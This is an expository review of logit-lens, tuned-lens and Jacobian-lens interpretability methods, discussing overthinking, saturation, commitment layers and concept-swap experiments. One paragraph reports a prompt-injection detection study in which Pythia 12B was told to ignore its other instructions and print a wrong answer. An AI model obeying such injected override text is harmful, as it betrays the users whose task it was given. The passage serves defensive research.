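Whether a late change is a mistake depends on the task. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models prompts like "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", where the pattern calls for 7. In Gemma-2-9B, six attention heads add the extra 1. When the researchers replaced the outputs of these heads with outputs from a prompt containing ordinary sums, the model went from 86 percent correct on this task to zero and gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had minimal effect. A researcher who scored the layers by ordinary arithmetic would count a change from 6 to 7 as an error, although the model was following the prompt.

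*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) instructed a 28-layer model not to use a certain word. When the model obeyed, the word's decoded probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell, as the user wanted, but when it failed, the probability kept rising.

The component responsible also varies. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied models that miscount the letters in words. Probes (small classifiers trained on internal vectors) found the correct count inside the models, while the logit lens showed late layers suppressing it. Most of the suppression came from the last feed-forward network, whereas in GPT-J it came from attention heads.

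### One label repeated eight times

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reports a larger fall in readout accuracy. All eight demonstrations had the label "cat", and the test item was something like "barks, fetches sticks", which should get "dog". Six models with up to 8 billion parameters got at most 12 percent of such items right. In Llama-3.2-1B, the readout was correct on nearly all items at layers 9 to 11 and on none by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model encodes the correct answer and then overrides it.

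The scoring makes this conclusion doubtful. The right answer to every scored item was "dog", and a readout counted as correct if "dog" had a higher probability than "cat". A lens that gave "dog" the higher probability in the middle layers regardless of the text would also score 100 percent. Liu argues that a comparison with balanced prompts controls for such a bias, because both conditions use the same lens and the same word. It does control for the bias in the difference between the conditions, but the balanced prompts also scored nearly 100 percent at layers 9 to 11 and then dropped to 49 percent. Balanced labels don't make most models worse at recognizing a dog, so part of the early success may come from the lens. Scoring "cat" items at the same layers would help to settle this.

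Liu's patching results are stronger. In Pythia-1B, Liu copied the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 from a run with balanced demonstrations into the run with only "cat" labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 of the balanced run. Across all 560 possible sets of three layers, patching recovered only 18 percent of the gap on average, so attention in a few particular layers carries much of the effect of the labels. But the balanced prompt contains the label "dog", and the copied outputs may contain information about that label, so successful patching doesn't show that the model already had the answer and lost it.

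Unlike Halawi and colleagues, Liu found no improvement from zeroing the heads most associated with the error, and it damaged performance on balanced prompts. Copying a single false label can't be the whole explanation either. When the demonstrations used a mixture of five nonsense labels, the models put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on those labels combined and less than 0.2 percent on "dog".

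### When the top token stops changing

The usual measure of early decision is saturation, the point after which the top token no longer changes. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, define a saturation event as an update that moves the model's final prediction into first place, where it remains through the last layer. If a readout's top tokens are "cow, cat, dog" and an update moves "dog" into first place for good, the prediction saturates at that update.

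In tests on 10,000 examples of Wikipedia text, only about 12 percent of a 24-layer GPT-2's predictions settled in the first half of the layers, and 27 percent had settled by layer 18. Another 34 percent settled only at the last layer. Predictions settled earlier in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, with 35 percent settling in the first half and 15 percent at the last layer. Some tokens are decided early, but this was not typical in GPT-2.

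*Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) extended the definition to lower ranks. The $k$-th saturation layer is the first layer from which the $k$-th ranked token stays the same through the final layer. In one example from the 48-layer GPT2-XL, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46. On average across 60,000 tokens of news text, the ranks also tended to settle in order, with first place before second and so on.

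Their analysis included only tokens whose top prediction settled within the first 85 percent of layers, which in GPT2-XL means by layer 40. This would exclude their "toy" example. The filter leaves enough later layers to study, but it prevents the results from showing how common early decisions are.

They interpret the order as a series of tasks, in which the model determines the top-ranked token and then switches to the second. But the same order appeared, more weakly, in a GPT2-XL with random weights, which has no answer to decide on. They take this as a sign that the order comes from the architecture. A simpler explanation may be that the gaps between neighbouring scores tend to be largest at the top of a long ranking, so small updates are less likely to change first place than fourth.

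They also tested the switch by intervention. They chose two positions in a text where GPT2-XL eventually predicted the same token but settled on it at least 10 layers apart. They copied a vector from the early-settling position into the next layer at the other position. If the vector came from the saturation layer or later, the prediction often settled immediately. If it came from an earlier layer, this almost never happened. But vectors from after saturation already rank the shared prediction first, and earlier ones generally don't. The result shows that a top-ranked token tends to stay top-ranked when its vector is copied into a similar context, which is a weaker finding than a separate signal to start the next task.

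### What a stable top token leaves out

Saturation depends only on which token ranks first, so the top token's probability can rise from 3 percent to 90 percent without affecting it. In the worked example, two vectors had identical readouts, but the later layer kept "cat" on top for one and changed the answer to "car" for the other, so a layer that doesn't change one prediction may be essential for another.

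Lioubashevski and colleagues found signs of useful computation after the top token had settled. When GPT2-XL's top-ranked token was wrong, its second-ranked token was right 32 percent of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, compared with 17 percent if it settled only at the last layer. Some of this difference may arise because easier predictions settle sooner. Still, lower-ranked tokens matter when sampling from a model's output, and a test based only on the top token misses changes to them.

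Halawi and colleagues' ablation shows that later layers can change an answer that is already readable halfway through a model. It doesn't test whether layers after saturation are idle, because it concerns prompts on which late heads change the answer.

### Commitment layers

Recent work often describes the logit lens as showing when a model commits to an answer. Barez and colleagues do too, although they call the method correlational. In their illustration, a 12-layer model completes a repeated sequence, and the correct token enters the top 20 at layer 6 but ranks first only at the last layer. The layer at which the model commits therefore depends heavily on how "commits" is defined.

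*The Hard Decision Layer* defines commitment on multiple-choice questions as the layer where the average rank of the model's final answer improves most. The study tested four models on 100 questions from each of four datasets. Its results include the accuracy of the readouts on common-sense questions.

| Model | Commitment layer | Before it | From it on | At the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
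| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

Only Qwen fits the idea of a single decision well. Llama and Granite gained 16 or 17 points after the commitment layer, so for many questions the final choice came later. The definition also guarantees that every model has a commitment layer, since some layer must have the largest improvement.

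The readout tracks only the option labels, such as A, B, C and D. A model could identify the correct option well before layer 25 and convert it to a letter there. The study's comparison of labels fits this possibility. With Roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy on a science dataset was 57 percent from layer 25 on and 77 percent at the end. With letters, the figures were 70 and 72 percent. The questions and answers were the same, so the lens at least partly measures how the model writes the answer. The study includes no intervention that could separate identifying the answer from converting it to a label.

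*Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) uses a definition closer to saturation, in which an answer settles at the first layer from which the leading label matches the final answer and stays there. In all but one of the models, more confident answers settled earlier. The study suggests that models commit sooner when they are more confident. But if the winning label's lead grows steadily across layers, answers with a larger final lead will also tend to settle earlier, even without a distinct moment of decision.

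Different measures can disagree widely about the layer at which a preference for an answer begins. Across 30 items, *Hidden Commitment* (2026) found that a preference between two answers appeared in the logit lens at a median layer of 4.5. With a measure based on another internal signal, the onset was at layer 11, and with one based only on attention, it was at layer 15. *Hidden Commitment* interprets the layer-11 signal as a later stage of commitment than the first preference between tokens.

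*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that models that write out their reasoning commit to an answer late. The answer's probability stayed near chance in the early layers and often rose sharply close to the end. Removing the answer token's direction from the internal vectors changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55 percent of cases, depending on the model and task. This shows that the direction affects the output, but it is weaker evidence about when the model commits. The unembedding uses that same direction to score the answer, so removing it near the end is bound to have an effect.

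An answer can also appear late in the logit lens because earlier layers represent it in different coordinates, as in GPT-Neo. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that in Gemma-2-9B, a trained probe typically detected the answers to analogy questions in earlier layers than the logit lens did. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that one computation became visible six layers earlier with a trained lens.

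## Replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct for the differences in coordinates between layers that make the logit lens fail on models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. But the same training can also teach the lens to output the answer when the layer represents only an intermediate step toward it.

### One trained map per layer

The tuned lens adds two things to the logit lens. The first is a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. It stands in for the average of everything the later layers will add, which the logit lens sets to zero. The second is a matrix $A_\ell$, which converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the final layer. The readout is then

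$$\text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell))$$

An affine map multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. The tuned lens needs the matrix as well as the constant because layers differ in more than their averages. In Pythia 12B, for instance, two directions with very high variance appear at layer 4, in addition to the steady drift between layers.

Training leaves the model itself unchanged and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. At each position in a text, it compares the model's final distribution $p$ with the readout $q$ and reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

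$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum, which runs over the vocabulary, is zero when the two distributions match and grows when the lens gives little probability to tokens that have high probability under the model. Each map starts as the identity, so the lens begins as a logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained the maps for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens, and a full set took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

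The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own predictions instead of the words that came next in the text, so that training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model hasn't learned. This addresses a common worry that trained decoders solve a task themselves instead of reading off the model's solution. However, the lens can still do some of the computation that the later layers would otherwise do.

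### Better predictions from early layers

Belrose and colleagues measured readout quality by perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a prediction is split between. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens across the models they tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters. On BLOOM 560M, it helped whether or not the decoder also kept the model's last layer, so it does more than nostalgebraist's earlier repair for GPT-Neo, which was to keep that layer. It was also much less biased towards particular tokens than the logit lens.

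*Darkness Visible* (2026) tested both lenses on a 12-layer model, measuring how often each lens's top token matched the actual next token over 204,800 tokens.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The tuned lens revealed usable information in the early layers that the logit lens did not, but accuracy rose with depth under both. The general finding that predictions improve layer by layer therefore holds with either lens, at least in this model.

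Two further results suggest that the maps mostly correct for drift in the coordinates. First, a map trained for one layer usually works on neighbouring layers with a modest loss, which is larger when the two layers' statistics differ more. Second, the maps carry over to fine-tuned versions of a model. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, the lens's readouts were at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than those of a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On chat data, they found no significant difference.

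### Whether the lens and the model use the same directions

A trained decoder can rely on features that happen to predict the output but that the model never uses. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction in the residual stream whose removal changed the tuned lens's readout most. They removed a direction by replacing the residual vector's component along it with that component's average over a dataset. They then repeated the search, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to those already found. Finally, they removed each direction from the residual stream while the model ran and measured how much the model's output changed.

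At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects of removing a direction on the lens's output and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model. The converse held less well, because removing even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

The second test measured whether the lens and the model respond in the same way. In Pythia 160M, the researchers took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the vector's components along them with components from an unrelated text. They then compared the change in the readout with the change in the model's output, using a measure similar to the cosine of an angle. The two changes agreed more closely in later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat more closely for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

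These experiments make it unlikely that the tuned lens relies mainly on irrelevant correlations. However, they test how well a readout predicts the model's output, so they don't directly test claims about an English stage whose content no longer appears in that output.

### Overthinking under the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to repeat Halawi and colleagues' false-label experiment on three models that the logit lens decodes poorly (BLOOM 560M, GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-Neo-2.7B). In most models and tasks, at least one layer before the last gave better answers than the full model.

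They illustrate this with SICK, a dataset that tests how well a model judges the relation between two sentences' meanings. With false demonstrations, calibrated accuracy in all three models peaked at 40 to 45 percent in an early layer and fell to chance by the last. Chance is about 33 percent because SICK has three possible labels, so the decline was roughly 7 to 12 points. Halawi and Steinhardt also co-wrote this paper, so it extends their own work and isn't an independent replication. Belrose and colleagues didn't remove attention heads from these models, so the models lack the kind of causal evidence that exists for GPT-J.

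Still, the result is more informative than another logit lens curve would be. Training pushes the tuned lens towards the model's final output, which here is often wrong, so any distortion from the training target should make the decline harder to see. The decline appears anyway, probably because the lens uses only the vector at one position and can't account for information that late attention heads will bring in from other positions, such as the false labels that late heads copy in GPT-J.

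When the tuned lens reads out the right label for a review, the model may have represented only the review's sentiment, without yet having that label as its answer. The logit lens has the same problem, but the tuned lens is more vulnerable because its map can learn from ordinary text to convert a positive sentiment into a word like "positive". It would do the same on a prompt with false labels.

Belrose and colleagues also tried to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker adds to a prompt to change what the model does. They told Pythia 12B to ignore its other instructions and print a particular wrong answer, then looked for unusual patterns in the answer probabilities across layers. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, one detector separated attacked from normal prompts perfectly with the tuned lens (a score of 1.00, where 0.5 is chance) but scored only 0.78 with the logit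 lens. But a baseline that used one middle layer's vectors, without decoding them into answers, matched or beat the tuned lens on eight of nine tasks. Attacked prompts evidently look different inside the model, but they could do so even if the model never reaches the right answer in earlier layers and replaces it in later ones.

### How training can remove an English step

Extending the earlier calculation with "flower" and 花 shows how training a tuned lens could "optimize away" the English signal, as Wendler and colleagues feared. The first two numbers in the residual stream again represent the concept of a flower and the language, with positive values for English. A third number is 1 if the prompt calls for a Chinese answer and 0 if it calls for an English one. The unembedding rows are (2, 1, 0) for "flower" and (1, −1, 0) for 花, so the third number doesn't directly affect the scores. The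 calculation again leaves out normalization.

Suppose the middle vector is (1, 1, 1). The scores are then 3 for "flower" and 0 for 花, so the logit lens gives "flower" a probability of 95 percent. The later layers subtract three times the third number from the second, which turns the vector into (1, −2, 1). This changes the scores to 0 for "flower" and 3 for 花, so the model gives 花 a probability of 95 percent.

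During training, the identity map has a KL divergence of 3.9 bits on this prompt, because it shows "flower" where the model outputs 花. The lens can remove the whole penalty by learning the later layers' rule:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -3 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = 0$$

| Middle vector | Answer language | Logit lens ("flower" / 花) | Tuned lens | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
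| (1, 1, 0) | English | 95% / 5% | 95% / 5% | 95% / 5% |
| (1, 1, 1) | Chinese | 95% / 5% | 5% / 95% | 5% / 95% |
| (3, 0, 1) | Chinese | 95% / 5% | 5% / 95% | 5% / 95% |

The second row has an English component at the middle layer, but the tuned lens shows only Chinese. The third row has no English component, yet both lenses give the same readouts for it as for the second. So if an English word appears under the logit lens but not under the tuned lens, the model may have had an English step that the tuned lens's training removed from the readout, or it may never have had one.

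The tuned lens would also pass both causal tests here. Changing the third number from 1 to 0 switches both its readout and the model's output from 花 to "flower". The logit lens would fail because its readout doesn't change, even though only the logit lens shows the English component in the second row. A lens can predict very well how a change will affect the output and still be misleading about what the vector represents at that layer.

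How much the tuned lens hides depends on what the vector already contains. If the model determined the answer's language only in a later layer, the vector would not yet contain the third number. With equal numbers of English and Chinese prompts in the training data, the lens could then do no better than an even split between the two words for the flower vector, and half of the English signal would remain. The training text also matters, because a lens trained on little Chinese text has few examples from which to learn when "flower" becomes 花.

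*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* fitted tuned lenses on text balanced across 27 languages, so the lenses had a good opportunity to learn such conversions. On prompts with no English in the source or target, the logit lens gave English considerable probability in the second half of the layers, while the tuned lens gave more to the task's languages. The paper concludes that the tuned lens may partly convert evidence of an intermediate language into evidence of the output language. The same shift would occur if the tuned lens had corrected a bias towards English tokens in the logit lens, as in the third row of the table.

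*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, argues that the tuned lens learns correlations with the output instead of causal effects on it, according to the summary in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). When a prompt requires an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens therefore tends to show the final answer instead of that step.

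### Frequent words as early guesses

A trained lens can also add words that the logit lens doesn't show. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B as the models continued passages from English Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus ranked first more than 75 percent of the time, compared with about a third in the final output. Almost 80 percent of these first-layer predictions had changed by the last layer.

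Gupta and colleagues interpret the frequent tokens that the tuned lens decodes from early layers as statistical guesses. Early layers have gathered little context, so the best available prediction is a common word such as "the", which later layers replace with something that fits the passage. The pattern disappears under the logit lens, where most of the top tokens in early layers come from outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode early layers. That is plausible, but the tuned lens's training could also have produced the guesses.

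They checked for this in two ways. First, they compared each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average in the model's final output. The two matched closely, whereas the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability in early layers. But a lens can pass this check without using the model's vectors at all. If an early vector contained no information about the text, the best lens would ignore it and use the constant $b_\ell$ to produce the average of the model's predictions. The averages would then match exactly, and every readout would have the same common token at the top.

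KL divergence gives frequent tokens more influence on the training, which might teach the lens to handle them better than others. In the second and stronger check, Gupta and colleagues cut the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000 and retrained the lens. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers, so its frequency in the training data is unlikely to explain the result on its own.

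They also argue that the dominance of frequent tokens in early layers isn't an artifact of training, because all the maps have the same training objective and an artifact would therefore affect every layer. This doesn't follow, because the same objective pushes a map closer to an average prediction when the vector contains less information. In a comparison on problems with known intermediate steps, the tuned lens did work largely through its constant term in early layers.

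The constant can't explain all of Gupta and colleagues' data. About a fifth of the frequent tokens ranked top at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B match the final prediction. A lens that always output "the" would probably match much less often, since "the" makes up only 4 to 5 percent of the text. The vector must contribute something, perhaps just the current word, because "the" is likely after "of" but not after "a". The experiments don't establish that the model itself makes a guess. That would require later layers to use the early preference for "the", which neither check tests.

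### Function words, facts and lost answers

This uncertainty also affects Gupta and colleagues' finding that easy words need fewer layers. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. A lens that outputs common words by default would produce a similar difference. If it showed "the" in every readout up to layer 20 and the true output after that, "the" would seem to need one layer and every other word twenty.

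Default guesses are a less likely explanation for the results on facts. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled an answer three tokens long, such as "New York City", the first token reached the top rank around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The later tokens are easier to predict once the first is in place, and few of them are common enough to be default guesses. Single-token answers appeared around layer 15. Longer answers needed more layers than single-token ones only when the models recalled the fact correctly.

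Early guesses also complicate counts of correct answers that a model later loses. In the 12-layer model that *Darkness Visible* examined, the tuned lens's top token was correct in at least one layer at 47 percent of positions, but the final output was correct at only 39 percent. So at roughly 8 percent of positions, the correct token appeared in some layer but was later replaced. Some of these cases may resemble overthinking, but a lens whose top token is often "the" will sometimes be right by chance where the final output is wrong. Halawi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same layers with correct and false demonstrations.

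### A test of when the options are in place

For multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues found two phases under the tuned lens. The valid options, such as A, B, C and D, rose to the top ranks in the first half of the layers, and the model chose between them in the second half. They tested this with activation patching, copying a vector from a prompt that asked whether a text was positive or negative into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but after a certain depth it answered "positive" or "negative".

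The tuned lens predicted this depth well in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B. The prediction was the first layer at which the top-ranked tokens were exactly the valid options. In Llama3-8B the predicted layer was too late, partly because "neutral" ranked among the top choices for sentiment although it wasn't an option. The experiment is good evidence that the type of answer is in place by the middle layers of these models. Because it replaces the entire vector, it doesn't show at which layer the model chooses one letter over another.

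### Wrong answers and the depth of commitment

If models need more layers for difficult questions, their answers to those questions should settle later. The usual measure is prediction depth, the layer at which the top answer saturates. Belrose and colleagues compared it with how late in training Pythia 12B's answer to each question became stable. Under the tuned lens, answers to questions that took longer to learn tended to settle in later layers on all 11 tasks they report, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. The logit lens gave a weaker correlation on eight of the tasks and sometimes the opposite sign. For QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. The choice of decoder can therefore heavily affect which answers seem to settle early.

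Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used the tuned lens to compare correct and incorrect answers in five models on 11 multiple-choice datasets. They treated incorrect answers as more uncertain. The probability of the model's eventual answer rose abruptly at about the same layers in both groups, but then stayed somewhat lower for incorrect answers.

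Incorrect answers tended to settle later, but the relationship was weak, so an unusually late answer is a poor sign that the model is wrong. The paper's table lists 85 correlations between incorrectness and prediction depth, including some datasets in several versions. Of these, 81 are positive and 58 are below 0.3. (The paper's text gives different shares, 97 percent positive and 80 percent below 0.3.) A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9 percent of the variation, and the highest value in the table is 0.48.

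The researchers also found that in some models, the gap in depth between correct and incorrect answers was larger on datasets where the model did better. They suggest that more competent models might learn to adapt their use of layers to uncertainty. The trend was significant in two of the five models and just short of significance in a third. The two largest models showed no significant trend, which counts against extending the idea to more capable models.

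Correctness is only a rough measure of uncertainty, since a model can be confidently wrong or guess correctly. This may be why the result differs from that of the study of Japanese focus particles, which measured confidence directly. Kim and colleagues also calculated probabilities over the answer labels alone, so the abrupt rise may only show the model converting its chosen option into a letter. That could happen at the same depth whether or not the choice was right.

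## Comparing lenses on problems with known intermediate steps

To test whether the tuned lens hides intermediate steps, researchers need problems whose intermediate steps they already know. One example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The answer is 8, but the model first has to work out that the animal is a spider, and "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used six sets of such problems to compare the logit lens, the tuned lens and their own Jacobian lens.

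### How the Jacobian lens works

The tuned lens uses a map trained to match the model's predictions, while the Jacobian lens uses the effect of small changes. A slight change to one number in a middle-layer vector alters the final-layer vectors at the same position and at later ones. A Jacobian matrix lists the rates of change, with a row for each number in the final vector and a column for each number in the middle vector. An entry of 2 means that raising the middle number by 0.01 raises the final number by about 0.02.

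These rates vary between texts, so Gurnee and colleagues average them:

$$J_\ell = \text{mean of } \frac{\partial h^{L}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}} \text{ over texts and positions with } t' \geq t$$

Here $h^{\ell}_{t}$ is the middle vector at position $t$, and $h^{L}_{t'}$ is the final-layer vector at the same or a later position $t'$. The texts are 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. The readout is then

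$$\text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h))$$

With the identity matrix as $J_\ell$, this is exactly the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens has no constant term.

Averaging over texts weakens effects that depend on one context. The concept of a spider might raise the score of "8" in one text and "web" in another, but in many texts it makes the model more likely to output "spider" at some point. Later positions matter because models often store information before they use it. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Michael Jordan", but it may well appear a few tokens later.

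### Why regression skips to the answer

In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, treats the tuned lens as a form of linear regression, which finds the best guess at the final vector given the middle one. If a representation of "spider" in the middle vector usually leads to "eight" in the final one, the regression learns to turn "spider" into "eight". A Jacobian instead measures the effect of a very slight increase in the "spider" representation, which is too small to trigger the later steps of the computation.

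A small calculation without normalization shows the difference. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, which the unembedding uses directly as the scores for "spider" and "eight". At a middle layer, the vector is (2, 0) on texts about spiders and (0, 0) on other texts. A later layer adds 4 to the second number whenever the first is above 1.

| Readout of (2, 0) | Scores | "spider" / "eight" |
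|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (2, 0) | 88% / 12% |
| Jacobian lens | (2, 0) | 88% / 12% |
| Regression | (2, 4) | 12% / 88% |
| Model's output | (2, 4) | 12% / 88% |

Raising the first number from 2 to 2.01 doesn't change the added 4, so the Jacobian doesn't connect "spider" to "eight". The regression connects them because in this data the second final number is always twice the first middle number.

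The protection isn't complete. Suppose the 4 comes in gradually as the first number rises from 0.9 to 1.1. The rate of change in that range is 20, so if a tenth of the texts fell there, the average rate would be 2. The Jacobian lens would then turn "spider" into "eight", just as the regression does.

There is also a general result, Stein's lemma, that limits the contrast. If the middle vectors $x$ have a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and an output $g$ depends only on $x$, then

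$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1} \, \mathbb{E}[g(x)(x - \mu)]$$

The left side is the average rate of change and the right side is the slope from a least-squares regression, so the two methods would give the same map. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a similar argument to connect the Jacobian lens to the best linear readout, with corrections for vectors that aren't normally distributed and for nonlinear layers. Nanda's explanation therefore requires real models to depart from these idealized conditions. They do, because the output also depends on other positions in the text, and a regression can pick up correlations with that information. The tuned lens also differs from ordinary regression because it matches probabilities instead of vectors.

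In the earlier calculation with "flower" and 花, the later layers followed a purely linear rule, so their Jacobian equals the matrix that the tuned lens learned. The Jacobian lens would therefore also show 花 and hide the English component. Experiments are needed to test how well it reveals intermediate steps in real models.

### Six sets of problems

Gurnee and colleagues chose intermediate steps that are single tokens and looked for them at one chosen position in each prompt. The arithmetic example in the table is theirs. The others come from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, which studied open models using similar problems.

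| Problem set | Example | Intermediate step | Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step facts | The colour of the fourth planet from the Sun | Mars | modest |
| Association | A passage about someone whom strangers stare at in shops | fame | modest |
| Multilingual | The opposite of "big", asked in Spanish | small | substantial |
| Order of operations | (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | 21, then 42 | substantial |
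| Poetry | The first line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | dog | substantial |
| Typos | "resturant" | restaurant | substantial |

A lens recovers a step at $k$ if the right token is among its top $k$ at any layer. The researchers plotted the share of recovered steps against the logarithm of $k$ and took the area under the curve. They scaled the area so that a lens scores 1 if it always ranks the step first. If $k$ ran from 1 to 100, a lens that always ranked the step tenth would score 0.5, because 10 is halfway between 1 and 100 on a logarithmic scale.

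The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worse than the other two. On a prompt about the fourth planet's colour, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but before 58 percent of the model's depth it showed only fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent onwards. "Mars" appeared in some of its readouts, but at lower ranks.

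The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry problems. For these problems, the researchers read the vector at a full stop or at the end of a line, where the next token reveals little about the concept. A lens trained to predict the next token is bound to do badly at these positions, even if it doesn't skip ahead to an answer. The two-step facts are better evidence of skipping ahead, because there the tuned lens shows the final answer instead of the intermediate step.

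The Jacobian lens also has the advantage of taking later positions into account. Nanda points out that versions restricted to a single position beat the logit lens only slightly, so most of the Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens comes from the later positions. But the tuned lens did worse than both the logit lens and these restricted versions, so its last place can't be due only to the Jacobian lens's use of later positions.

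A step counts as recovered at any layer, so the score doesn't reflect how early a lens finds it, though finding steps earlier is often the Jacobian lens's advantage. Irrelevant words elsewhere in the readout don't lower the score either, so a lens with a high score can still mislead someone who doesn't know which word to look for. Nanda expects many false positives from the Jacobian lens.

### Removing and swapping a step

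Each lens also gives every token a direction in the residual stream. To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues removed the one for the intermediate step and measured how much the output distribution changed. On the two-step facts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction. This measure favours the Jacobian lens somewhat, since its directions come from effects on the output.

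Swapping two concepts is a stricter test, because it predicts a specific new answer. For "spider" and "ant", the researchers put the two directions into a matrix $V$ and calculated how much of each the vector contains, $c = V^{\dagger} h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then exchanged the two amounts:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $\sigma$ swaps the entries of $c$. A vector with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything outside these two directions would stay the same. After the swap, the model answered 6 instead of 8.

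On 50 two-step questions, swapping the Jacobian lens's directions produced the predicted answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping directions from the other two lenses produced it substantially less often in all three models.

The "spider" direction might contain some of the "8" direction, in which case the swap would change the answer directly instead of through the intermediate step. To check this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concepts with swaps of the answers at different depths. The concept swaps took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, as one would expect if the model computes the animal before the number of legs. When Nanda ran the comparison on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, the two kinds of swap were about equally effective on some prompts, so the separation may be less clear in other models.

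The arithmetic example gives separate evidence that the intermediate steps occur in order. In Opus 4.5, the Jacobian lens ranked 21 first at around 71 percent of the depth, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that each number mattered at the depth where the lens ranked it first.

### Predicting the output and recovering the steps

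Gurnee and colleagues also measured how well each lens predicts the model's next token. The ranking was nearly the reverse. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the model. So low perplexity, Belrose and colleagues' main evidence for the tuned lens, doesn't establish that its readouts reliably show intermediate steps.

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens entirely because of its constant term. The two lenses' directions for individual tokens had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and when the researchers removed the constant, the lenses gave almost identical readouts. The tuned lens's matrix, which is meant to correct the coordinates, had almost no effect.

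Their conclusion that the tuned lens ignores its input in these layers goes slightly too far, because a constant shifts the readout without necessarily removing all variation. If the constant raises the score of "the" by 3, "the" will rank first on every text in which no other word was more than 3 ahead. The top token will mostly be the same, but it can still depend on the text. But the improvement over the logit lens does come from an adjustment that is the same for every text.

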